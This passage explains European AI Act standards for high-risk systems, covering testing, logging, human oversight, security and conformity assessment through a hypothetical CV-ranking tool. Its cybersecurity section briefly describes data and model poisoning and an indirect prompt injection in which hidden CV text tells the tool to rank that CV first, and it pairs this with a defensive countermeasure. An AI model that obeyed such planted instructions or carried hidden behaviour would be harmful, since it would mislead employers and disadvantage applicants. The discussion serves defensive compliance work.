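Until the European standard exists, providers can use guidance such as the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guide is not binding, and it still uses the old number, prEN 18229-2, for the draft on accuracy and robustness.

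### Why the same test gives different results

Standards normally rely on tests that give the same result in different laboratories. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why this is difficult for AI. The same model can respond differently to the same input, because many systems use random numbers to produce an answer. Engineers can fix the random numbers, the hardware and the software versions, but customers use systems with changing loads and regular updates. A repeatable laboratory result may therefore not describe any system in actual use.

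Bisconti and Galisai propose to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. A tester would hold all conditions fixed for a baseline measurement, then vary them in a controlled way and report how much the results change. Two laboratories testing the CV-ranking tool could therefore get different shortlists and still agree. If repeated runs usually differed by half a point, a gap between men and women of 9.0 points in one laboratory would agree with a gap of 8.7 in the other. This variation between runs is in addition to the margin of 5.4 points either side, which reflects only the choice of applicants. They also suggest that providers supply a ready-made test environment so that outsiders can repeat the measurements cheaply.

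Data also change after release. Job titles fall out of use, new kinds of employer buy the tool, and applicants learn to write CVs to suit it. As this happens, results from tests before sale become a less reliable guide to the tool's performance, but repeating the full evaluation every month could cost more than a small company can afford. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what a provider should monitor continuously, what it should test at intervals and which changes require a formal reassessment.

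Benchmarks, shared test sets for comparing systems, are another way to measure these properties, and the AI Act encourages them. But systems often score well on them by picking up superficial patterns, and performance can drop sharply when the data change slightly. If there were a public benchmark for CV ranking, developers would probably tune their tools to its particular CVs. The benchmark could still expose a bad tool, but a high score would be poor evidence that a tool works for a given employer's applicants.

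### Who sets the number?

Under Bisconti and Galisai's division of labour, horizontal standards would define test methods and sector standards would set thresholds. A hospital and a railway could then use the same method with different limits, and no sector would have to invent its own statistical methods.

Medical device manufacturing shows how this could work. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, examine AI that inspects products such as pacemakers and heart valves for defects. For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically want 95 per cent confidence that the method catches at least 99 per cent of defects. A standard formula turns this into a sample size, provided the system misses nothing:

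*n* = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The manufacturer must therefore test 299 defective parts, and the system has to catch every one. An inspector can check that in an afternoon. Finding the parts is difficult because a good factory produces few defects. Manufacturers may use artificial defects, but they have to show that these resemble real ones.

Recruitment has no such convention, and its experts would find it harder to agree on one. Recruiters disagree about who is well qualified, whereas engineers can usually establish whether a heart valve has a crack. Hiring software also has no established committee with decades of experience in setting limits.

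So most of the upper layer in the layered approach is currently missing. Luxembourg's July 2026 list of JTC 21's main projects includes no standard for recruitment, credit or education. In early 2026, international members were voting on whether to start a document on bias in AI that healthcare organisations buy and use, but health is already one of the sectors most active in AI standards. The missing thresholds are mostly for uses where the main danger is to people's rights.

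Tamponi and colleagues would add a catalogue of possible disturbances for each sector and a repository of good test methods that the standards bodies keep up to date. Providers could propose new methods and share their experience. The repository would also list suitable benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. It could be updated to reflect new research much faster than a standard that takes three years to develop. But its contents would only be informative, so following them would give no presumption of conformity, and providers have an incentive to propose tests they can pass.

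Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. The company could start with a few employers who agree to read every CV, to see which applicants the tool misses. Even without a pass mark, a recruitment standard could make different tools' results comparable by specifying which error rates every provider reports, for which groups, with how many applicants, and who labels the CVs.

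## What must a system record, explain and withstand?

Tests before sale cannot show what the CV-ranking tool later did with a particular applicant, or whether the recruiter considered anything beyond its ranking. The AI Act therefore also requires high-risk systems to keep records, come with usable instructions, let people intervene, and resist attack. JTC 21 has issued drafts on all four subjects, but the Commission has not yet cited any of them.

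### Logging: which events, and for how long?

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229-1, sets out what the logs are for. The draft text in the iTeh Standards catalogue lists four purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or have changed substantially;
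- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- letting deployers monitor it in use;
- keeping extra records for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

The draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including a change in the input, accuracy, security status or data quality. An expected change that fails to happen also counts, as when a recruiter never opens the shortlist.

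The provider chooses which events to log based on the hazards it has identified, and has to keep reassessing that choice because a system can present risks the provider did not identify before sale. For example, the company with the CV-ranking tool did not expect hospitals to use it for hiring nurses, so it would have had little reason to log the type of job.

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a lost job opportunity, that could take years, since applicants often learn of a discriminatory pattern only when a journalist or regulator exposes it. But long retention conflicts with data protection law, which limits how long a company may keep personal data. The provider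 will have to justify how long it keeps the logs, and may need to replace names with codes.

### How the two logging texts fit together

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to build a logging system, and prEN 18229-1 connects logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) calls the two texts the clearest example of this layered approach in the AI Act programme. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while prEN 18229-1 was still at enquiry.

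The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some of the international text counts as part of its requirements. A provider will therefore need both documents, along with the standards on quality and risk management, which are also normative references in the draft.

The enquiry version of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN circulated in November 2025, groups the triggers for logging into three kinds. Some come from normal operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. Others come from automated monitoring that detects an attack, unwanted bias or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. The rest are human interventions.

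That version has two weaknesses as support for Article 12. First, it names both prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on risk, as suitable ways to decide which events matter. A provider that chose the international guidance could log events that threaten its business instead of those that threaten applicants. The European draft avoids this by referring only to prEN 18228. Second, the enquiry version says only that log entries "should" have timestamps. A log without times is nearly useless for reconstructing what happened, so the final text or the European standard needs to say "shall". Weaknesses like these may be why ETUC expected the international standard to support Article 12 only "at least in part".

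The catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European text and 14 June 2027 for the international one. Even if both are published on time, the Commission would have only about six months to cite the European standard before the duties for the listed uses begin.

To show compliance with Article 12, a provider would present a list of logged events, the reason for logging each one, and extracts from real logs. Under ISO/IEC 24970, the provider would also document how precise the timestamps are, what limits it set for privacy, and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. An assessor could then pick a past decision and ask the provider to reconstruct it.

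### A log entry from the CV-ranking tool

A log entry in ISO/IEC 24970 can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and an indication of severity. The entry below follows that pattern, with invented details.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2028-03-14T09:12:07+01:00 |
| Source | Ranking service, version 3.2 |
| Event | Ranking produced |
| Data | Vacancy V-5521, nurse; 64 CVs received; applicant A-0387 placed 34th; CV file fingerprint 9f2c |
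| Severity | Warning: job outside the intended purpose |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the CV file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. Suppose later entries show that recruiter R-12 opened all the CVs ranked 21 to 40 within 40 seconds and then rejected those applicants.

An investigator could establish that the hospital used the tool for a job it was not designed for, that the tool issued a warning, and which version produced the ranking. If the company had kept that version and the CV, the investigator could run the ranking again with and without the applicant's career break. If she moved from 34th to 12th without the break, that would be strong evidence that the tool had marked her down for it. The log would also show that the recruiter followed the company's rule about opening CVs but defeated the rule's purpose by spending an average of two seconds on each.

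The entry alone does not explain the ranking. For the purposes of Article 12, the logging draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A tool that was biased when it went on sale and remains biased in the same way could pass both checks. To find a pattern of discrimination, the investigator would need many entries and some way of knowing which applicants belong to which group.

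Access to logs is also limited. The article *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, explains that under ISO/IEC 24970 outsiders may see logs only if they have permission and can keep them secure. A rejected applicant would normally have to rely on an authority or a court to obtain them.

### What the provider must tell the employer

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. JTC 21's draft on this subject, prEN 18229-2, contains requirements and guidance for all sectors, according to StandICT.eu. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the draft is meant to help providers deal with transparency throughout a system's life.

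The main evidence is still the instructions for use, because the Act lists what they must contain. For the CV-ranking tool, they might include:

- **Purpose and limits:** the tool ranks applicants for office jobs, and the company has not tested it for nursing or manual work.
- **Performance:** in tests, 1 per cent of well-qualified applicants with a career break never had their CV read, provided recruiters opened places 21 to 40.
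- **Interpretation:** the score compares applicants for one vacancy and does not measure how well someone would do the job.
- **Oversight:** a trained recruiter must be able to move applicants up the list and reopen rejected applications.
- **Planned changes:** the company retrains the model every six months and reports any change in the error rates.
- **Operation:** the tool needs certain hardware and maintenance, and the employer can export its logs.

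The second item is the most useful to an employer and the easiest to write badly. A provider could truthfully state that the tool in the accuracy example was 84.4 per cent accurate, but an employer could not tell from that figure that the tool missed half of the well-qualified women. A good transparency standard would require the provider to report error rates for the relevant groups and the conditions under which it measured them.

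Transparency has two common meanings, which lead to different documents. VDE quotes an international technical report that defines it as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". A company could satisfy that definition by handing over its source code, which few personnel departments could read. Compliance with Article 13 instead depends on whether the deployer can interpret the output. The provider could test this by giving recruiters the instructions and ten sample rankings and checking whether they draw the right conclusions, which would be better evidence than a longer manual.

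Portail Qualité lists two international documents from 2025 that companies can already use. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the kinds of information people may need about an AI system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers methods for explaining a model's results. Neither gives a presumption of conformity.

Article 13 does not give applicants a right to this information. Other articles require the employer to tell them that it uses a high-risk system and, in some cases, to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Data protection law adds duties for fully automated decisions. But an employer can explain only what it understands, so if the provider's instructions are poor, the explanations applicants get will usually be poor too.

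### What human oversight involves

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) also lists duties for the deployer, who must appoint people with the competence, training and authority for the task, and suspend use if a risk or malfunction appears.

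The contents list that DIN published for prEN 18229-3 divides oversight into three categories. In the CV-ranking tool, they could work as follows:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Each month, a recruiter rereads a sample of rejected CVs |
| Intervention after an alert | The tool stops and asks for a decision when the job is outside its purpose |
| Continuous monitoring | A recruiter checks each ranking before using it |

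The provider has to link these measures to its risk scenarios and consider how quickly a person would need to react. The draft has a separate clause for systems in which a person cannot intervene in real time, such as software that blocks a payment within milliseconds. Another clause deals with cases where one person receives more alerts than they can handle.

The draft also distinguishes between ways of intervening that people often treat as the same. A recruiter disregards the output by reading the CVs without using the ranking, overrides it by moving an applicant up the list, and reverses a decision by reopening a rejected application. The system may also need a safe state, which for this tool could mean showing the CVs in order of arrival.

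Remote biometric identification has stricter rules. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate. The draft includes clauses on technically blocking unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent. Under the logging draft, the system must also record who took part in the review.

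### Do reviewers notice the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of this tendency. But awareness may not be enough to prevent it, and experienced professionals can also be affected.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right assessment.

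| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The test was small, and real reviewers may have more time and information.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in hiring. In the experiment, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. People working without AI, or with an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. They took on the bias of the system they were supposed to check, even though choices made without AI showed no racial preference.

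The experiment most relevant to European law comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI support. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness. Better training on how AI works would not change that priority.

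Design can reduce the problem. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from the AI harmed their judgements more when they saw it before forming their own view than after. A CV-ranking tool could therefore have recruiters assess a few CVs before showing them the ranking. Employers may resist this, because they buy such tools to avoid reading CVs.

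These experiments are good evidence against assuming that a reviewer will catch subtle errors just because the system has an override button. They don't prove that human oversight is useless, because they test only whether people notice a machine's errors in a particular setting. A person can also stop a system that has obviously failed or correct a decision after a complaint.

### Can a standard require oversight that works?

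A standard can easily require the means for oversight, such as an override button, a training manual and a named person in charge, and an assessor can check these quickly. The provider has much less control over whether a recruiter using the system has enough time to review its ranking of candidates, or whether a manager criticises recruiters who depart from it.

But the means of oversight are not enough if the provider relies on it to reduce a risk. In the earlier example, the company counted on recruiters to find 60 of the 80 well-qualified applicants with career breaks who still dropped out of the top 20. Its limit of 2 per cent allows 40 of the 2,000 to go unread, so recruiters must find at least half of the 80. If they find only 40 per cent, 48 applicants go unread and the risk is 2.4 per cent, which is above the limit.

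The provider can measure how many ranking errors recruiters catch by placing wrongly ranked test CVs in a pilot, without telling them which ones they are. It should repeat the test after a few months, because people who have seen hundreds of good rankings will probably check less carefully. A standard could require this test and a detection rate high enough for the risk calculation to hold, without fixing one rate for all sectors.

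The draft may partly achieve this. Its contents list includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, on testing for it, and on limits to the residual risk when the provider leaves oversight to the deployer. If these become firm requirements with measurable results, the standard will require more than the means of oversight. If providers only have to run the test, they could record a poor result and still sell the system.

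A standard can reasonably let a provider count only the risk reduction it has demonstrated in realistic conditions. Demanding a guarantee would be unfair, because it would make the provider responsible for an employer's understaffed personnel department. If recruiters in the pilot catch few errors, the provider should improve the ranking itself. The logs can show whether later users behave like those in the pilot.

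The German consultation on the draft ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. ISO and IEC are also writing guidance on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105), but guidance cannot require a provider to run such tests.

### Attacks that conventional security misses

Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The draft standard prEN 18282 covers weaknesses that arise from how AI systems learn and process data. CEN groups the main weaknesses as follows. The examples are invented.

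| Weakness | What it means | Example for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | False hiring records teach the tool to favour one university |
| Model poisoning | Someone tampers with the model or a ready-made component | A downloaded language model contains hidden behaviour |
| Manipulated input | Someone crafts an input that makes the system fail | A CV contains hidden text that tells the tool to rank it first |
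| Confidentiality attack | Someone extracts the model or information about its data | A competitor copies the tool by submitting many CVs and studying the scores |
| Model flaw | A weakness in the design or configuration that someone can exploit | The tool gives long CVs an undeserved advantage |

For each of these, the draft has clauses on how to prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it and control its effects over time. This range is sensible because no known technique blocks all such attacks. Another clause covers threats to generative AI. The hidden text in the table is an example of what the draft calls indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that the system will later read. The company could remove invisible text before the tool reads a CV, and flag any CV whose score changes sharply when the text is removed.

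Under the draft, a provider would have to show which parts of its system need protection, which attacks are plausible, and how it tested the defences. The tests include attempts to poison the data, extract confidential information and combine several methods, as a determined attacker would. The provider would also have to state how much it assumes the attacker knows, because a system that resists an uninformed outsider may fail against a former employee who knows the model.

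The draft lets providers use alternatives when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify the choice in the technical documentation. Small firms and unusual systems need that flexibility, but it also makes weak justifications possible. According to its scope, the draft will include "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and these will have to come from the clause on acceptance criteria for tests.

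The draft's definitions of risk are also a problem. It repeats the AI Act's definition, which concerns harm, but separately defines "cybersecurity risk" as loss or disruption caused by an incident. A note to that second definition mentions harm "to an organization". An applicant who loses a job because someone else manipulated the ranking has suffered harm, even if the company has lost nothing. The draft does require providers to link cybersecurity risks to the system's overall risk controls, so a careful provider would consider harm to the applicant, but JTC 21 should still correct the note.

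National bodies have already consulted on the draft. Lithuania's enquiry, for example, ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to its national standards body. The catalogue lists publication for 12 January 2027, the earliest date among these drafts.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and ETSI's standard

prEN 18282 does not cover conventional security, such as protecting servers and passwords. Yet Article 15(5) also applies to conventional attacks, such as an intruder using a stolen administrator's password to alter the CV rankings. A provider that follows only prEN 18282 will therefore still have to prove that it meets the rest of Article 15(5).

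The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could fill much of this gap. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027 under the text adopted in 2024. That is nine days after the AI Act's duties for the listed uses begin. If a high-risk AI system is also such a product, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer shows in its declaration of conformity that it has achieved the level of protection Article 15 requires. That includes protection against AI-specific attacks, so prEN 18282 remains useful.

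Standards for that law have also started to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a standard on general principles for product security, published on 18 November 2026. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are preparing more than 30 others. The new standard covers products such as routers, smart locks, browsers and password managers from design to decommissioning, including cloud functions that support them.

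The route may not be open to every provider. The Cyber Resilience Act probably applies if the company sells its CV-ranking tool as software that employers install, but if employers only use the tool through a website, it may be a service and not a product under that law. The company would then have to show the tool's conventional security under Article 15 by other means, perhaps with an established information security standard.

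ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, overlaps with prEN 18282. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI models and systems, from design to end of life, and includes ordinary precautions such as protecting infrastructure and managing suppliers. A company could use it as a broad baseline and prEN 18282 for detailed work on AI-specific attacks. But prEN 18282 has no normative references, so it does not require any part of ETSI's standard. A provider that follows EN 304 223 alone gets no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

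## How does following a standard change the way a system is approved?

A company with a CV-ranking tool does its own approval, whether or not it follows a cited standard. Following one only changes what the company has to prove if an inspector asks questions. For a company that sells facial recognition, following a cited standard can determine whether an outside organisation must examine the system before sale.

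In both cases, the process ends with the CE marking, which is the provider's statement that its product meets EU requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), calls the marking an indicator of conformity rather than a test of it. The provider, not an authority, adds the mark after a conformity assessment. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the assessment.

### The routes in Article 43

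| Type of system | Who assesses it | What following cited standards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, credit and education | The provider | The burden of proof |
| Listed biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied the standards | The burden of proof and possibly the assessor |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law names | The burden of proof and, for some products, the assessor |

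The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the official wording, but its paragraph on products predates the 2026 amendment.

Annex VI sets out the provider's own assessment, known as internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It then checks that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the documentation instead.

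The listed biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. Their providers can choose between the two procedures only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. They must use a notified body if:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- they have not applied the harmonised standard, or have applied only part of it;
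- common specifications exist, but they have not applied them;
- the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

Only the last condition limits the notified body's involvement to the part at issue. Read literally, the rule would require a full outside assessment even for a provider that skipped one clause of the logging standard and followed everything else. This gives providers a strong reason to follow the standards in full.

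A biometric provider can use standards to justify self-assessment only if they cover the requirements for the system itself, which are in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. EN 18286, the only cited standard, mainly supports Article 17, which is in Section 3, so no biometric provider could justify self-assessment in December 2026. If the standard on accuracy or robustness is still missing when the duties begin in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will probably need a notified body, unless the Commission has adopted common specifications.

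### The CV-ranking tool, from design to CE marking

The company would go through these steps:

1. It confirms that the tool is high-risk, which follows from its use in recruitment.
2. It sets up its quality management system, probably using EN 18286, and prepares the technical documentation. For each requirement, it names the cited standard it applied or describes its own solution.
3. It carries out the three checks of internal control. AESIA advises providers to document these checks and give the work to qualified staff who know the system.
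4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance.
5. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software.
6. It registers itself and the tool in an EU database.

Annex VI does not require the people doing the checks to be independent of the development team, but a sensible company would pick some who are. Suppose they find that the documentation describes version 3.1 of the tool, while the company intends to sell version 3.2, which reads foreign degrees differently. The company must repeat the affected tests and correct the documentation before anyone signs the declaration.

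No authority has to see the file before the tool goes on sale. Citing more standards would not change that, but it would shift the burden of proof if an inspector later questioned the tool.

A system needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. Adapting the tool to rank nurses would probably count as a substantial modification, because the company designed and assessed it for office jobs.

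### Facial recognition with and without standards

Suppose another company sells a system that identifies banned spectators in camera images of a stadium crowd, in a country where the law allows this. If the company has fully applied cited standards for all the requirements in Section 2, it can follow the same steps as the CV company. It may still choose to have a notified body assess the system, perhaps because stadium owners trust an outside certificate more.

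Without those standards, the company must apply to a notified body to have its quality management system and technical documentation assessed. It must also declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another body, which makes it harder to look for a lenient one.

The notified body can access the training, validation and test data where it needs them. It can ask for more evidence and must run its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means have failed and it gives reasons for its request.

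If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, and the company adds that body's identification number to the CE marking. If the training data fall short, the company must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the company and decides whether changes that could affect compliance need a new assessment.

Assessing a biometric system could take a long time. AESIA reports that approval of medical devices in Spain used to take six to twelve months on average and now takes up to eighteen. If biometric assessments took twelve months, a company wanting a certificate by 2 December 2027 would need to apply by 2 December 2026. Facial recognition may be quicker or slower to assess than a medical device, but the first assessments are unlikely to be fast because the field is new and has few assessors.

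If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the provider can't choose its notified body. The market surveillance authority, usually a data protection authority, takes that role instead. The same authority would later have to investigate a system it had approved. It knows the system well, but it may be reluctant to admit that it missed something.

### The documents each provider must hold

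The table covers the CV-ranking tool and the stadium system.

| Document | CV-ranking tool | Stadium system, self-assessed | Stadium system, notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including risk management, test results and the plan for monitoring after sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of standards applied, or a description of other solutions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
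| Record of the provider's own conformity checks | Yes | Yes | Not for this procedure |
| Applications to the notified body, its decisions and its certificate | No | No | Yes |
| EU declaration of conformity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logs under the provider's control | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Providers must keep the main compliance documents for ten years after the system goes on sale. Notified bodies must accept the simplified technical documentation that smaller firms may use.

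### Medical devices and other regulated products

The maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump must meet both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. It follows the assessment procedure in the medical device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. If a medical device also has a listed use, such as recognising patients' emotions, the maker still follows the medical device procedure.

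The European Union's Digital Omnibus extended the assessment to the AI quality management system required by Article 17 of the AI Act. The manufacturer can include the AI procedures in the quality system it already runs for medical devices, but it must also show that it meets the duties the Act adds on bias, logging and human oversight.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip AI Act duties because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The AI Act may well duplicate product law on managing the risk that a pump delivers too much insulin. The overlap is less obvious for bias in the data used to train the pump's software, since good average results can hide that bias.

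Standards can also change the procedure for some products. Lifts always need a notified body, but a toy maker can avoid one by fully applying the harmonised standards for toys. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the maker keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2, and these do not exist yet.

However, the Omnibus also states that manufacturers do not have to choose an outside assessment just because a product contains a high-risk AI safety component. The two rules are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing. The more specific condition on standards probably prevails, but toy makers should not have to guess. The guidelines due in August 2027 could settle this.

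### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Accreditation and designation are separate steps. A national accreditation body checks that an organisation is competent to do a particular kind of assessment. A notifying authority in a member state then decides whether to designate the organisation under the AI Act, and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

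The Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. To approve the stadium system, a notified body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Other codes cover text, audio, generative AI and new technologies, including agents. The codes for listed uses cover only biometrics, because no other listed use requires a notified body.

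The number of notified bodies for AI in late 2026 is uncertain but probably very small. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it to assess all three kinds of biometric system. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports its claim to be the first "officially authorized" organisation for this work. The claim refers to accreditation, so it does not show that any member state had designated DEKRA as a notified body.

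*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most member states were behind schedule in creating the authorities that designate these bodies. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported a warning from Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB's members would gain from easier designation, but the European Commission also cited delays in designating assessment bodies when it proposed the Omnibus.

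The Omnibus is meant to speed this up. Where product law provides for it, an organisation can submit one application for designation under both that law and the AI Act. Notified bodies for products may also assess AI requirements before being designated under the Act, if an authority has already checked that they meet certain conditions on independence and AI expertise. These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

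According to a recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product duties begin on 2 August 2028. But the article sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that applies on time may be able to continue after that. A medical device maker may want to ask its notified body now what it plans to do.

### What prEN 18285 is meant to add

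Annex VI sets out what a provider must verify but not how many records to examine, who should examine them or how to settle a disagreement within the company. JTC 21's draft standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, could cover such details. According to DIN, it specifies procedures for both internal control and assessment by a notified body, and is for providers preparing for or carrying out an assessment. Providers of systems that are not high-risk can use it voluntarily.

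StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* gives a different main audience, the organisations that develop and run certification schemes. That description may be older, since JTC 21 relaunched the drafting team in 2025. DIN's version would be more useful to the CV company, which will never deal with a notified body for its tool.

prEN 18285 may have limited legal effect even if the Commission cites it, because Article 43, like Article 17, is outside Section 2. Following the standard would make a self-assessment more orderly and easier to inspect, but it would not replace the technical standards that a biometric provider needs to assess itself. For now, providers can consult CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report that reviews existing methods and tools.

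### What to do before the standards are cited

A provider of the CV-ranking tool can complete internal control without any cited standard. It can use the drafts as its own method, record which version it followed and explain how the method meets each article. When the final standard appears, the provider should compare it with the draft and close any gaps. The work is unlikely to be wasted, but the provider bears the burden of proof until the standard is cited.

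A biometric provider should contact prospective notified bodies early and ask about their designation and waiting times. Any provider can also apply to a regulatory sandbox, and each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. AESIA notes that authorities and notified bodies take sandbox reports into account, which can speed up an assessment.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act and does not let a biometric provider choose self-assessment. A notified body could use the audit reports behind the certificate as evidence that certain procedures exist, but would still have to assess the quality management system against Article 17. The certificate may help a company win customers, but it is a poor purchase for one that mainly wants to comply with the Act.

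### A trial of self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify a facial emotion recognition system themselves. The system came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. No harmonised standards were available, so they used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a detailed questionnaire and covers six dimensions of trustworthiness.

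They had assessed the original software in earlier work, but nobody maintained it any more, so they could only list its faults. This time they rebuilt the model, tested it, improved it and assessed it again. For lack of time, they examined only reliability and fairness and left out other dimensions that also carried medium risk.

The rebuilt original model was correct about 54 per cent of the time when choosing between anger, fear, calm and surprise. Its average confidence was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a random guess. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the four-option maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. The model therefore barely favoured any one answer, even when it was correct. The earlier document review had missed this.

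The data also did not include people's sex, race or age. The researchers used other software to add labels, brought in a third dataset and trained a much larger model.

| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model passed on both dimensions, with accuracy above the minimum of 60 per cent. The researchers tested the two models on different data, however, which makes the improved model look somewhat better than it should. Higher confidence is also not always better, since a model that averages 78.7 per cent confidence but is right only 68.2 per cent of the time is overconfident.

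The fairness result is more worrying, because the system passed even though its accuracy fell to 45.6 per cent for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68 per cent for younger people. The researchers could not find more training data for the older group and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. They disclosed the problem and said it would need fixing before certification for other uses. Accuracy was also 3.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.9 points, but the researchers considered both differences acceptable.

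The attempt did not achieve legal compliance because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not a conformity assessment under the Act. The researchers also had no quality management system, which Article 17 requires. Under Article 43, a commercial provider of this system would have to go to a notified body, because emotion recognition is one of the listed biometric uses and the harmonised standards are missing.

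Autischer and colleagues show that a structured self-assessment can uncover faults and lead developers to fix them. Their study covers one small system, and they had no sales to lose by reporting a weakness. A company preparing to launch a product might have been less open about its results for people over 70.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The practical case for self-assessment is strong at the moment. If every recruitment, credit and education system needed assessment by a notified body, the few available would have long queues, and small firms would suffer most. The provider also knows its system better than an outsider does. Software changes often, and sending each important change to a notified body could delay useful corrections as well as risky changes.

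An outside assessment does not guarantee quality. The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees, and certifiers in other industries have missed serious faults. A notified body with little experience of recruitment might check the CV company's paperwork thoroughly and still overlook a poor choice of fairness metric.

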